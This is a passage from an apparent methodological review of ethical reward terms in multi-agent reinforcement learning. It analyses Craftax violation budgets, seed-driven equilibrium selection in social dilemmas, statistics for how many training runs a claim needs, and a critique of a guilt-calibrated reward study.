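The gap to the weighted sum is much larger, but less of it may be due to the method. Singh and colleagues argue that the comparison favors the weighted sum because its return is slightly higher. But if both methods lie on the same frontier, a higher return comes with more violations, so the weighted sum should have a longer tail. At a weight of 0.1, the weighted-sum agent loses 1 point and gains about 2.5 for each kill, so it still benefits from killing. The per-episode agent also loses 1 point for its first kill, but a second would remove nearly all its credit for the episode.

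A control experiment suggests that the method itself helps. Weighted-sum agents that could also observe their running totals had a worst-decile mean of 1.12 at a return of 32.5, close to the 1.18 at 32.9 for ordinary weighted-sum agents. Seeing the totals was evidently not enough to match the per-episode agent, though the control had a lower return than that agent.

### How often did the per-episode agent kill?

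In the Craftax study, one table gives the share of the per-episode agent's episodes that contained a violation as 0.48, and another gives it as 0.56. The reported standard deviation of 0.50 fits 0.56 better. If 56% of episodes contain a kill and 0.4% contain two, the standard deviation is 0.504, which rounds to 0.50. With 48%, it would be 0.508, which rounds to 0.51. The table with 0.56 gives 0.48 for the capped agent, so the other table's 0.48 may have ended up in the wrong row.

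If 0.56 is right, the per-episode agent killed about 56 animals per 100 episodes and the capped agent about 49, even though the per-episode agent had fewer bad episodes.

Singh and colleagues' moral argument for judging each episode is that good conduct in one episode does not undo harm in another. That is true, but the average also counts every kill. Judging each episode is better only if a second violation in the same episode is worse than a first violation in a different one. That is plausible for cutting trees in a forest that stops regrowing after too many are cut, but harder to defend for killing a cow. The worst-decile mean ignores kills outside the worst tenth of episodes, so it would be 1 both for an agent that killed once in every episode and for one that killed once in every tenth episode.

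Larger budgets did not raise the agent's return either. As the budget rose from 1 to 2 and then 4, the return fell from 34.15 to 34.00 and 33.24, while the worst-decile mean rose from 1.04 to 1.50 and 2.10. An agent with a budget of 4 can behave as if its budget were 1, so the lower return must come from the learning process or from chance.

### A rule that never mattered and a seed that collapsed

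In Proportional Force, even the agent with no penalty struck a distant creature only about once in 70,000 steps, so we can't judge the training methods by the agents' near-perfect compliance with the rule against such strikes. The rule is also crude, because it treats shooting a distant archer that is attacking the agent as unprovoked.

The learned utility did worse there, reducing return by about 1.5 points without making the agent any safer. This utility was a neural network trained on pairs of episodes that the researchers ranked by their own rule. None of its training episodes for Proportional Force contained more than one violation. For episodes with a return of 40, the network assigned a higher utility to three violations than to one.

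Sustainability was a real test, and the per-episode method appeared to do much better than the capped one, but the figures for its agent cannot all come from a single pool of episodes. At a return of about 34.5, the per-episode agent had more than one violation in 10% of episodes, against 55% for the capped agent. The mean number of violations in the worst tenth of episodes was 1.14 for the per-episode agent and 3.73 for the capped agent. If 10% of the per-episode agent's episodes had at least two violations, those would be the worst tenth, and their mean would be at least 2, not 1.14.

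The figures are compatible if they are averages over three seeds with very different results. For example, one seed might exceed the budget in 30% of episodes and have a worst-decile mean of 2.4, while the other two never exceed it and have means of 0.5. The averages would then be 10% and about 1.13. Singh and colleagues report that one Sustainability seed collapsed, although elsewhere they write that every method converged without collapse. They don't say which method the collapsed seed used, so it is unclear whether this explains the mismatch. They also call Sustainability the weaker test, because the agent had little to gain from using its budget.

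### When several agents are involved

The Craftax detector recognises a kill by the creature's death. With several agents, a dead cow would not show who killed it. Recording who struck last solves that problem, but the blame may still fall on the wrong agent. For example, if a rule in Harvest forbids taking the last apple in a patch, and four agents take one apple each from a patch of four, only the last agent breaks the rule, although all four helped to destroy the patch.

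Some harms can't be attributed to any single agent. If a fish stock collapses when the total catch exceeds 100, and five agents catch 30 each, removing any one agent would only lower the total from 150 to 120, and the stock would still collapse. The difference reward described earlier, which compares the outcome with and without an agent, would therefore assign no responsibility to any of them. Giving each agent a quota of 20 would make violations countable, but a researcher would then have to decide whether agents with different needs should have equal quotas.

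An agent may also keep a rule because others never give it the chance to break the rule. Tennant and colleagues' deontological agents avoided betraying cooperators partly by choosing partners that always defected. Researchers can account for this by dividing violations by opportunities. Two betrayals in 100 rounds are a violation rate of 2% if the partner cooperated every time, but 20% if it cooperated only ten times. Researchers can also train agents without the ethical term in the same environment. If those agents rarely break the rule either, compliance is not evidence that the term works.

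### Tests with unfamiliar partners

Agents that train together may cooperate only because they have adapted to each other. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021) introduced a standard test for this. Agents can train in a world before being tested there with partners they have never met, without further learning. The games have 2 to 16 players.

*Melting Pot 2.0* (2022) distinguishes two kinds of test. In resident mode, the tested agents outnumber the unfamiliar agents they play with, and the test shows whether they still cooperate. In visitor mode, the tested agents are the minority and may have to adopt the majority's conventions.

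In both modes, the Melting Pot score is the average return of the tested agents. This is a reasonable measure of competence but not of ethics. For example, a defector visiting a group of cooperators in the prisoner's dilemma would earn 5 per round, while a cooperative visitor would earn 3. To test compliance with Melting Pot, a researcher would also have to report the residents' returns and count the visitor's violations.

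Later work also tests agents with new partners. *Generalizable Agent Modeling for Agent Collaboration-Competition Adaptation with Multi-Retrieval and Dynamic Generation* (2025) uses Melting Pot games, including Cleanup and the prisoner's dilemma, to test agents with teammates that have pre-trained policies. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (2025) applies the approach to language-model agents, which interact in natural language, and argues for varying incentives and social roles as well as partners.

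*Coopetition-Gym v1* (2026) makes it easier to vary the incentives, because its standard procedure includes training agents on different types of reward. Researchers can also calculate its environments' equilibria exactly, which helps them work out whether an agent cooperated against its own interest or did what benefited it most. This is hard to tell in Melting Pot's pixel-based environments.

### Measuring a stable disposition

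In December 2025, Ghasemi and Crowley argued that evaluation should go beyond checking rules or adding up rewards. Virtue ethics treats honesty as a lasting habit, which a day without lies doesn't establish. They propose looking for similar habits in agents by replacing an agent's partners ("partner-swap") or changing its incentives ("incentive-flip") and measuring how much of its good behaviour remains. They also want researchers to test whether agents resist exploiting flawed scores, and to state whose idea of justice or public benefit a test assumes.

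These tests would expose agents that behave well only alongside the agents they trained with. But an incentive-flip test is informative only if the agent keeps learning or can see the new payoffs, as Tennant and colleagues' language models could. Many trained agents choose their actions from what they observe and receive no reward after training, so changing the reward would not change their behaviour and they would all pass.

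If an agent trained on a weighted sum of task and ethical rewards keeps learning, it will break a rule once the gain from doing so outweighs the penalty. Measuring how large that gain must be before the agent changes its behaviour is therefore more informative than a pass-or-fail result.

Partner-swap tests have to allow for agents that change their behavior for good reasons. An agent that cooperates with cooperators and stops when a partner exploits it behaves differently with different partners but follows the same principle. Stability can show that an agent's conduct is a habit, but a researcher needs one of the other measures to decide whether the habit is good, because an agent that exploits every partner is also stable.

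## Why do identical training runs end differently?

Two training runs with the same game, algorithm, ethical term and weight, but different random seeds, can end in mutual cooperation in one run and mutual defection in the other. When a game has more than one equilibrium, small random differences early in training can determine which one the agents reach.

### What the seed changes

A new seed changes the neural networks' starting parameters, the actions agents try while exploring and the chance events in the environment. It can also change the order in which agents act or learn from their experiences. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson, Neumann and colleagues, 2023) compares the starting parameters to an animal's nature, and everything the agent later observes to its nurture.

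An agent that learns alone can often recover from an unlucky start, because the environment still rewards the same actions later. When several agents learn together, each one also learns from the others' early behaviour. If one agent happens to defect often in the first rounds, its partner learns that cooperating earns little and starts to defect too. Defecting is then the first agent's best reply, even if it first defected by chance.

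Zhang and Zhao (2026) give a rough measure of this effect in *Spatial Pattern Formation from Multi-Agent Learning in Public Goods Dilemmas*. They placed 448 cooperators, which produce a shared resource, and 192 defectors, which only consume it, on a ring of 64 patches. The agents could not change type, so they learned only where to move. All agents of a type began with identical estimates, so the randomness came from exploration, starting positions and the timing of decisions. Over ten seeds, the standard deviation of total welfare was 1 when everyone moved at random, 1 when only the defectors learned, 49 when only the cooperators learned, and 94 when both types learned at the same rate. Learning by the defectors alone did not raise it, probably because their movements do not shift where the resource is produced.

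When the cooperators learned four times as fast as the defectors, they formed bands that travelled around the ring in every run. Nothing in the environment favours left or right, but once enough agents happen to move one way, the two directions are no longer equivalent for the rest, and the whole population can learn a preference that began by chance.

### How a small difference at the start grows

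The penalty w for defecting on a cooperator, analysed earlier, leaves both mutual cooperation and mutual defection as equilibria once w is above 2. If the partner cooperates with probability p, cooperating yields 3p on average and defecting yields (5 − w)p + (1 − p). The difference is:

gain from cooperating = (w − 1)p − 1

This is positive when p is above 1/(w − 1), the threshold found earlier, which is 1/2 at w = 3.

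Suppose both agents start with the same probability of cooperating, and at every step each changes it by 0.1 times the gain. If w is 3 and both start at 0.52, the gain is 0.04, so both move to 0.524. The gain is now 0.048, so the next step is larger. The distance from 0.5 grows by a fifth at each step, and after 18 steps both agents always cooperate. If they start at 0.48 instead, both always defect after 18 steps.

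If the partner didn't learn, the agent's starting point would make no difference. For example, if the partner always cooperated with probability 0.6, the gain from cooperating would be 0.2 at every step, so the agent would end up cooperating.

If the common starting probability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, half the runs end in cooperation at w = 3 and three quarters at w = 5. Two agents would normally start with different probabilities, though. Under this learning rule, their average then determines the outcome, because the gap between them shrinks while the average moves away from the threshold. The last column of the table shows the result when each agent's starting probability is drawn separately.

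| Penalty w | Threshold | Runs that cooperate, same start | Runs that cooperate, separate starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1/2 | 50% | 50% |
| 4 | 1/3 | 67% | 78% |
| 5 | 1/4 | 75% | 88% |
| 11 | 1/10 | 90% | 98% |

Other learning rules give different shares. Peysakhovich and Lerer analyse agents that always choose the best reply to what they currently expect of their partner. If both expectations are above the threshold, both agents cooperate from then on, and if both are below it, neither does. If only one is above it, the result depends on the details of learning. For example, w might be 3, with agent A expecting cooperation with probability 0.6 and agent B with probability 0.4, and each moving its expectation a fifth of the way towards what it observes. If A acts first, it cooperates, B's expectation rises to 0.52, and both go on to cooperate. If B acts first, it defects, A's expectation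 falls to 0.48, and both go on to defect. If they always act simultaneously, they keep swapping roles and never coordinate.

The calculation also assumes that agents know the exact gain, don't remember earlier rounds and are equally likely to start at any cooperation probability. In practice, many learners begin by acting almost at random. In a game with two actions, both agents then start with a cooperation probability near 1/2, which is at the threshold when w = 3 and well above it when w = 5. Raising the penalty from 3 to 5 could therefore increase the share of runs that end in cooperation from about half to nearly all. In a game like Cleanup, random actions rarely produce useful cooperation, so agents may start far below the threshold.

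### A 50% average that fits no run

At w = 3, this model's mean cooperation rate is 50% because both agents always cooperate in half the runs, earning 3 each per round, and always defect in the other half, earning 1 each. The same mean could come from a game of Chicken in which one agent exploits the other in every run, or from agents that choose at random. Someone who deploys the agents from one run needs to know which of these three cases applies.

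Raising w to 5 lifts the mean to 75% when both agents start alike, because training reaches cooperation more often. The cooperating groups behave exactly as they did at w = 3. They never defect, so they never incur the larger penalty. A graph of the mean against the weight would be misleading here, because it would make the agents seem to become gradually more cooperative.

### Stag Hunts from many starting points

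In *Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Policy Gradients via Opponent-Aware Basin Entry*, Shcherbinin, Redina and colleagues (2026) trained pairs of agents on a Stag Hunt from a grid of 441 starting policies. They used ordinary policy gradient, which adjusts each agent's action probabilities towards higher reward. The pairs ended up cooperating from 27% of the starts, and a curve across the grid separated these from the starts that led to defection.

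Agents that allow for how their own behaviour will change what their partner learns cooperated from 43% of the starts. Most of the additional successes lay along the boundary, where a small push early in training can move a pair to the other side. In a separate test with 80 seeds, 34 pairs cooperated when this correction was switched off after a warm-up, compared with 33 when it stayed on and 25 when the agents never had it. The early part of training evidently determined the outcome. None of these agents had an ethical term, but the game they played, a Stag Hunt, has the same two equilibria as the game with a penalty for betrayal.

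A larger penalty for cooperating alone should raise the threshold and reduce the number of successful runs. *Discovering Diverse Multi-Agent Strategic Behavior via Reward Randomization* (2021) tested this with PPO and ten seeds per game. The reward was 4 for hunting the stag together and 3 or 1 for hunting a hare, depending on the partner's choice. Hunting the stag alone carried a penalty between 5 and 100. With a penalty of 5, an agent should hunt the stag only if its partner does so with a probability above 6/7. With a penalty of 100, the threshold is 101/102. The agents rarely reached the stag equilibrium, and did so less often as the penalty grew.

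Runs can also end differently when every agent starts with the same estimates. In a single round of Tennant and colleagues' Stag Hunt, cooperating gives a higher expected reward than defecting when the partner cooperates with a probability above 1/2. Their Q-learners acted at random at first, so each agent's partner began with a probability of exactly 1/2. Starting states and early random moves then determined which pairs of selfish learners ended in mutual defection.

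### One success and four failures

*Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) gives an example from a more complex game, again without an ethical term. Two neural networks play a prisoner's dilemma once, after each receives a noisy measure of how different their policies are. Cooperating only with similar agents can be an equilibrium, because an agent that becomes less cooperative also becomes less similar to its partner. Each agent loses 5 if both defect and 1 if both fully cooperate.

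The experiment used LOLA, an algorithm in which each agent accounts for how its own changes will affect the other's next learning step. In one run, both agents learned to cooperate, and they still did much better than mutual defection after a second phase in which they took turns training against each other's current policy. Four more runs with the same settings but different seeds failed. One ended the LOLA phase with costs of 4.99 and 4.93, barely better than mutual defection, and lost that advantage as soon as the next phase began. In another, the agents cooperated partially for a while but stopped before the LOLA phase ended.

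These settings were one of 128 combinations, each run five times. In six combinations, at least three of the five runs (60%) ended the LOLA phase with both agents better off than under mutual defection. The researchers ran each of these six another 20 times and got 1, 5, 6, 7, 10 and 12 successes, a total of 41 out of 120 (34%). The rate fell because the six were chosen for doing well in only five runs, and some of that early success was luck.

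### Prosocial agents, seed by seed

*Self-Referenced Social Preferences* reports results over eight seeds that were not used to choose the settings. In Cleanup, standard PPO learners with no ethical term collected 248 apples on average, with a 95% confidence interval of plus or minus 198. That implies a standard deviation of about 237 between runs, almost as large as the mean. In Commons Harvest, the same algorithm collected 211 apples with a standard deviation of only about 2. The variation therefore depends on the game as well as the algorithm. A likely reason is that the outcome in Cleanup depends on whether some agent learns to clean, whereas selfish agents in Commons Harvest reliably strip the apple patches.

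The study also includes Escape Room, where at least three of five agents must pull a lever at the same time to open a door. Each agent that pulls the lever loses 1, and each agent standing at the open door gets 10, so the best possible total is 17. In one version with a prosocial term, three agents pulled the lever and two left in every episode, on every seed. The rules treat all agents the same, so chance in training determines which ones pull the lever. If all five are equally likely to become lever-pullers, each agent averages 3.4 per episode over many seeds, but in any single run it gets either 10 or −1.

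Another version had a mean total of 15.75, with an interval of plus or minus 2.95. With eight groups and a maximum total of 17 per group, these figures are possible only if seven groups reached 17 and one reached about 7, so the mean doesn't describe either result.

A single run can also pull a mean upwards. Shcherbinin and colleagues trained neural networks on Overcooked, a cooking game in which two agents must cooperate, with 25 seeds per method. Agents that anticipated their partner's learning had the highest mean return, 4.77, compared with 3.10 for ordinary learners. The median was zero for every method, and one run with a return of 117 accounts for nearly all of the 4.77. The other 24 runs average about 0.1, so the higher mean is not evidence that the method usually helps.

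### Is it only poor tuning?

Sometimes runs fail because they are badly trained, and better settings would make every run succeed. Tennant and colleagues' equality agents, for example, needed only longer training to reach full cooperation. In most of LOLA's successful runs, the agents' costs also swung widely during training, and stopping a little earlier could have turned a success into a failure.

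Results can form two clusters even when there are not two equilibria. Patterson and colleagues trained 1,000 agents separately on Mountain Car, where the task is to drive a car up a hill. Most scored about −450 and some about −250, with a mean of about −425. Each agent was alone in its environment, so the clusters must have come from the learning process.

Three tests can help to tell the explanations apart:

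| Test | If the runs reached different equilibria | If learning failed or stopped too early |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze one agent and keep training the other | The other agent finds nothing better | The other agent improves |
| Train the whole group for longer | Failed groups stay where they are | Failed groups change |
| Raise the weight until cooperation dominates | Runs now agree | Runs still differ |

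In the first test, "better" has to mean a higher combined reward, because an ethical agent can often raise its individual reward by defecting. The unusual group in Escape Room might well fail this test. The group could earn 7 if three agents pulled the lever, one left and the fifth stood still. The fifth could then gain 10 by walking to the door, so the group would not be in equilibrium.

*Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* describes a version of the first test that needs less computation. It makes 10,000 small random changes to an agent and checks whether any helps against the agent's current partner. The researchers applied it to agents already trained to cooperate with copies of themselves and defect against random policies. Before the agents trained against each other, close to half of the changes helped. Afterwards, none helped in 25 of the 26 successful runs, and three helped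 in the remaining run. The agents were therefore probably close to an equilibrium, although the test could miss a very different policy that earns more.

The same experiment provides the best evidence that starting points matter. With this preparation, 26 of 28 pairs reached partial cooperation. Without it, none of 26 did, and they generally ended in mutual defection. In both groups, the agents in each pair learned against each other by the same method, so the method's settings cannot explain the difference. Mutual defection is also an equilibrium of this game, so it is hard to attribute the unprepared pairs' results to unfinished training.

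For the third test, a designer could replace the penalty for betrayal with a large penalty on every defection. This leaves only one equilibrium, so any remaining differences between runs must come from learning. Tennant and colleagues found no such differences for pairs whose moral rewards made cooperation the dominant strategy.

Changing the learning rate is less informative. Shcherbinin and colleagues rescaled it so that their ordinary learners' early updates were as large as those of agents that anticipated their partner's learning, and the share of starts that led to cooperation stayed at 27%. But *Soft Decentralized Expected SARSA* (2026) proves that the learning rate can matter even when both equilibria exist. For a simplified learning rule in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, between 1/16 and 3/4 of starting points lead to the cooperative equilibrium, and learning in smaller steps can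 increase the share. A learning rate that produces more cooperation may therefore lead more runs to the cooperative equilibrium without making the other equilibrium any less stable.

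## How many training runs does a claim need, and how should they be reported?

The number of training runs a claim needs depends on how much the runs vary, how small a difference matters and how much risk of a wrong conclusion the researcher accepts.

### What an error bar can mean

Suppose three training runs of one method end with cooperation rates of 70%, 75% and 80%. The mean is 75%, and a researcher might report it with any of three measures of spread:

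- **Standard deviation:** how much do runs differ from one another? Here it is 5 points.
- **Confidence interval:** how precisely do we know the mean over all the runs the method could produce?
- **Tolerance interval:** in what range will most individual runs fall?

The usual 95% confidence interval is

mean ± t × s/√n

where s is the standard deviation between runs, n is the number of runs, and s/√n is called the standard error. The multiplier t allows for the fact that a few runs give only a rough estimate of s. Patterson and colleagues list it as 4.303 for three runs, 2.262 for ten and 1.962 for a thousand. For the three runs above, the half-width is 4.303 × 5/√3, or 12.4 points, so the interval runs from about 63% to 87%.

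A tolerance interval needs two percentages: the share of all possible runs it should contain and the confidence that it does, such as 90% of runs with 95% confidence. The table compares the half-widths of the two intervals when the standard deviation is 5 points and the results follow a bell curve.

| Runs | Confidence interval for the mean | Tolerance interval for 90% of runs |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | ±12.4 points | ±41.9 points |
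| 10 | ±3.6 | ±14.2 |
| 50 | ±1.4 | ±10.0 |
| 100 | ±1.0 | ±9.4 |

More runs shrink the width of the confidence interval towards zero, but the tolerance interval never gets narrower than about ±8 points, because the runs differ that much. The tolerance interval is more relevant to someone who plans to deploy the agents from one run, since that run's result may differ from the mean. Without assuming that results follow a bell curve, it takes 46 runs before the range from the worst run to the best contains 90% of all possible runs with 95% confidence.

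The difference between a confidence interval and a tolerance interval matters most when results form two clusters. In the earlier model of a penalty for betrayal, half the runs ended in full cooperation and half in full defection. With 100 such runs, the 95% confidence interval for the mean cooperation rate is about 40% to 60%, which contains none of the runs. The tolerance interval is 0% to 100%.

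Researchers also use the standard error as an error bar, which makes results look more certain. With three runs, a bar of one standard error on each side contains the true mean only 58% of the time, compared with 77% for a bar of one standard deviation. An unlabeled "±" could therefore mean very different things.

### How many runs does it take to detect a difference?

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether an ethical term raises the cooperation rate and trains n runs with the term and n without it. Each group of runs is called an arm. A common standard accepts a 5% risk of finding a difference that doesn't exist (a false positive) and a 20% risk of missing a real one (a false negative). The number of runs per arm is then approximately

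n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (s/d)² ≈ 15.7 × (s/d)²

where d is the smallest difference worth detecting. The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 20% risk.

If the standard deviation between runs is 5 points, detecting a 5-point gain takes 16 runs per arm, and detecting a 2-point gain takes about 99. Halving the difference to be detected quadruples the number of runs needed. Three runs per arm are enough only when the difference is much larger than the variation between runs.

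Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, show this calculation with two versions of a standard algorithm learning to control a simulated running robot. With five runs each, the versions had average scores of 3,523 and 4,905, with standard deviations of 1,341 and 990. The gap of 1,382 was not statistically significant (p = 0.1), but five runs each left a 51% chance of missing a true gap of that size. Ten runs each reduced that chance to 19%, and the difference was then significant (p = 0.0037).

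It is also easy to find a difference where none exists. Colas and colleagues compared five runs of a program with five more runs of the same program and got p = 0.031, which most researchers would report as significant.

The formula also needs a value for s, which small pilot studies tend to underestimate. In one of their examples, the right number was 17 runs per arm, but a plausible underestimate of s from a five-run pilot would have given 7. They therefore recommend a pilot of at least 20 runs, followed by somewhat more runs than the formula gives. The choice of d should be based on what would matter in practice, because using the gap from a pilot that happens to show a large one would give too few runs.

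### When each run either succeeds or fails

If every run ends in full cooperation or full defection, the result is a count of successes, and formulas based on a standard deviation can fail badly. When three runs out of three cooperate, the standard deviation is zero, so the confidence interval above has zero width, as if the method were certain to work. The bootstrap, a popular alternative, has the same problem. It draws new samples from the observed runs, with replacement, and measures how much their means vary. If every observed run cooperated, every new sample has a mean of 100%, so the bootstrap interval also has zero width.

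For three successes in three runs, the 95% Wilson interval for a proportion is 44% to 100%. A method that cooperates in only 44% of runs would succeed in all three about one time in twelve. A more cautious exact interval has a lower bound of 29%.

With three training runs per method, a comparison of two methods cannot reach the usual 0.05 threshold on a two-sided exact test. Suppose all three runs with an ethical term cooperate and all three without it defect. If the term made no difference, any three of the six runs were equally likely to be the cooperating ones, which gives 20 possibilities. Two of these are as extreme as the observed split (all three with the term or all three without it), so p = 2/20 = 0.10, the smallest value possible with three runs per method. A perfect split gives p = 0.03 with four runs per method and 0.008 with five.

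In Wei and colleagues' harder version of Cleanup, both agents cleaned in 9 of 10 runs with their altruism-and-fairness formula and in 2 of 10 with inequity aversion, a difference for which the same test gives p = 0.005. In the version where the cleaning beam always worked, the counts were 6 and 3, which gives p = 0.37. Ten runs per method were enough to detect the first difference, but detecting the second would take many more. Showing that a heavier penalty for betrayal raises the share of cooperating runs from 50% to 75%, as in the earlier model, would take about 58 runs at each penalty level.

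Rare failures are the hardest outcome to rule out. Patterson and colleagues trained DQN, a neural-network form of Q-learning, on a navigation task where about 5% of runs failed badly. About 60% of the time, a set of ten runs would include no such failure, and the method would look better and more consistent than it is. It takes 59 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. Ten runs without a failure are compatible with a true failure rate of up to 26%, which is too high to claim that a method reliably prevents harm.

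### Why published advice ranges from five runs to a hundred

Colas and colleagues ask for a pilot of at least 20 runs. Jordan, White and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, conclude that each combination of algorithm and environment needs at least 100 runs. For cooperative multi-agent learning, Gorsane, Mahjoub and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a Standardised Performance Evaluation Protocol for Cooperative MARL*, recommend ten runs. Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026), in *CRAX*, find little gain from using more than five runs on most tasks. These numbers serve different purposes, so they conflict less than they seem to.

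Jordan and colleagues studied how often 95% confidence intervals contain the true value. They ran eight algorithms on 14 standard environments about 334,000 times each, so they knew the true averages almost exactly. They then drew small samples from these runs and treated each sample as a separate study. Bootstrap intervals for an average over the environments missed the true value too often until the samples had around 100 runs. The paper isn't entirely consistent about this threshold, and in one place gives it as 10, 50 or 100 runs depending on how the average weights the environments.

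Their test is also stricter than most comparisons of ethical terms. With eight algorithms and 14 environments, they divided the permitted error rate by 112 to account for multiple comparisons, so each interval needed a confidence level of about 99.96%. A small sample gives little information about outcomes that rare. A hundred runs is therefore reasonable for ranking many algorithms across many environments, but it is not a minimum for comparing two rewards in one game.

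In the CRAX study, Tomilin and colleagues measured how quickly an estimate improves with more seeds. They trained eight single-agent methods on eight simulated robot tasks with safety costs, using 20 seeds for each method on each task. The half-width of the 95% confidence interval, as a share of the mean, fell from about 90% with two seeds to 40% with three and 22% with five. It narrowed slowly after that, and they used ten seeds in their main experiments.

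Five runs are not enough, even though each additional run narrows the interval by less. If two methods have similar means and each mean is uncertain by 22%, the methods must differ by about 31% for the difference to be clear. With a constant standard deviation, going from five runs to 20 would still narrow the interval by more than 60%. On the hardest tasks, the half-width was still around 30% after 20 runs because some agents never learned anything useful. On two tasks, three runs gave a narrower interval than 20 because the first three happened to agree. Tomilin and colleagues did not test multi-agent methods, where results can also vary because runs reach different equilibria.

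Researchers can instead choose a statistic that needs fewer runs. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) proposed the interquartile mean, which drops the best and worst quarters of the results and averages the rest, so a few extreme runs can't distort it. Patterson and colleagues consider it most useful for averaging over many environments, some of which are trivially easy or nearly impossible.

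For compliance in a single game, the interquartile mean can leave out the bad runs a researcher needs to know about. If 16 of 20 runs average one violation per episode and the other four average 50, the mean is 10.8 but the interquartile mean is 1. The four bad runs don't affect the interquartile mean, although a designer using this method has a one in five chance of getting such agents. Patterson and colleagues make the same point about DQN, which in one task occasionally learned to jump off a cliff in every episode.

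Researchers disagree about which test to use. Colas and colleagues prefer Welch's t-test, which divides the difference between two means by its standard error and allows the two groups of runs to have different standard deviations. They found that the bootstrap gave about 10% false positives with five runs, twice the intended rate, and advise against using it with fewer than 20. Patterson and colleagues recommend the bootstrap for most comparisons because it assumes less about how the results are distributed. Welch's test is safer for the small samples common in this field, but neither test can account for a cluster of bad runs that the sample missed.

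### A thousand episodes from one run

Evaluation episodes are much cheaper than training runs, so it is tempting to use more of them instead. If R runs have E evaluation episodes each, the standard error of the overall mean is

√( (variance between runs)/R + (variance between episodes)/(R × E) )

Evaluating each training run on more episodes reduces only the part of the standard error that comes from variation between episodes. Suppose the standard deviation is 5 points between runs and 17 points between episodes within a run. One run with 1,000 episodes gives a standard error of 5.0 points, and more episodes cannot lower it below 5. Ten runs with 20 episodes each give a standard error of 2.0 points, with a fifth as many episodes in total.

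Mayoral-Macau and colleagues average results over 2,000 evaluation episodes in their Ethical Gathering Game. A "±" calculated over those episodes shows how much results vary between episodes, but not how much they would vary if training were repeated.

### Case study: a penalty based on human guilt

Mehta and Shah (2026), in *Calibrating Artificial Guilt*, tried to derive the ethical weight from human data instead of tuning it by hand. They used a public dataset in which 40 people chose between a safe payoff and a 50/50 lottery, sometimes for themselves alone and sometimes for a partner too, and regularly rated their happiness from 0 to 100. Mehta and Shah estimated how much more a partner's bad outcome lowered a participant's happiness when the participant had made the choice than when the partner had. They interpreted this difference as guilt and used its value, 1.118, as the weight.

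Two agents then played a similar game, taking turns to decide for both over 20 rounds. The deciding agent's reward was

(own payoff − w × partner's shortfall) / 30

The shortfall is how far the partner's payoff falls below the lottery's average, and it counts only if the agent chose the lottery. For example, suppose the safe payoff is 12 and the lottery pays 25 or 5, with separate draws for the two agents. The lottery pays the decider 15 on average. The partner has a 50% chance of getting 5, a shortfall of 10, so the average penalty is 5w. The safe option is better when 15 − 5w is below 12, which means w is above 0.6.

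Mehta and Shah trained one pair of agents for each of four weights, all with random seed 42, and tested each pair in 1,000 episodes:

| Weight | Origin | Safe choices |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No guilt | 10.1% |
| 0.5 | Arbitrary constant | 15.0% |
| 1 | One point of penalty per point of shortfall | 39.8% |
| 1.118 | Human data | 45.9% |
| – | People in the dataset | 48.4% |

Mehta and Shah conclude that agents behave more like people when the guilt weight is scaled to the human signal than when a designer chooses it. But their estimate of that weight, 1.118, has a standard error of 7.39, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about −13 to 16. That range includes every weight in the experiment and negative weights, which would reward an agent for its partner's bad luck. The one-sided p-value is 0.44, so an estimate at least this high would occur 44% of the time if the true guilt effect were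 zero. They acknowledge that the result isn't significant and call the weight a prior, a starting assumption for further work, but the estimate is too imprecise to give a reason to prefer 1.118 to 1.

A more serious problem is that the close match at 1.118 depends on an arbitrary choice of rating scale. The human estimate is in points of happiness per bad outcome, while the weight in the reward multiplies points of payoff. If participants had rated their happiness from 0 to 10, the same feelings would have produced a weight of 0.11, and the agents would probably have behaved much like the selfish ones.

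The measure of similarity is also weak. Mehta and Shah compare agents with people using KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. They apply it only to the overall split between safe and risky choices, so an agent that ignored the payoffs and randomly chose the safe option 48.4% of the time would score zero.

The 1,000 episodes are enough to establish that the pairs trained at weights 1 and 1.118 behave differently. The 6.1-point gap is about eight times its standard error across episodes. But with one training run per weight, we can't tell how much of the gap comes from the weight and how much from chance in training. Mehta and Shah argue that a fixed seed keeps the comparison focused on the reward. It gives the agents the same starting point, but using only one seed leaves open whether the gap would reappear with another.

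The experiment provides some evidence that a larger penalty leads to more safe choices. Theory predicts this, and four unrelated results would fall in the predicted order by chance only one time in 24. Safe choices rise by about 5 points for each 0.1 added to the weight, both between 0.5 and 1 and between 1 and 1.118. If that trend continued, a weight of about 1.17 would match the human rate even better, and a designer could find it by ordinary tuning, without human happiness ratings.

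If runs had a standard deviation of 5 points, detecting a gap of 6.1 points would take about 11 runs per weight, or 44 in total. Each run takes roughly an hour on one processor, so repeating the experiment would take less than two days.

### Three readings of the same ±

The worst-decile means from the Craftax study, each based on three seeds, show why error bars should be labeled. The abstract by Singh and colleagues reports 1.04 ± 0.07 for the agent with a per-episode budget, 1.14 ± 0.03 for the agent with a capped average, and 2.20 ± 0.20 for the weighted-sum agent, but it doesn't define the ±. The table shows Welch's t for each possible meaning. With so few runs, t has to exceed roughly 3.5 for a difference to be significant.

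| Meaning of ± | Budget against cap | Budget against weighted sum |
|---|---|---|
| Half-width of a 95% confidence interval | 5.7 | 23.6 |
| Standard deviation between runs | 2.3 | 9.5 |
| Standard error | 1.3 | 5.5 |

The per-episode agent's advantage over the weighted-sum agent is significant however the error figures are interpreted, but its advantage over the capped agent is significant only if they are half-widths of 95% confidence intervals. Even then, the conclusion depends on close agreement between three runs per method, and such agreement was misleading on two of the CRAX tasks.

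### Choosing the best of several weights

If a study compares each of five ethical weights with no ethical term, and none of the weights has any effect, five independent tests with a 5% false-positive rate have about a 23% chance of producing at least one false positive. Colas and colleagues recommend correcting for this. The simplest method, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance threshold by the number of tests, so each weight has to reach p = 0.01 instead of 0.05. In the earlier example, detecting a 5-point gain would then take 24 runs per arm instead of 16. If the question is only whether conduct improves as the weight rises, a single test for a trend across all the weights avoids the correction.

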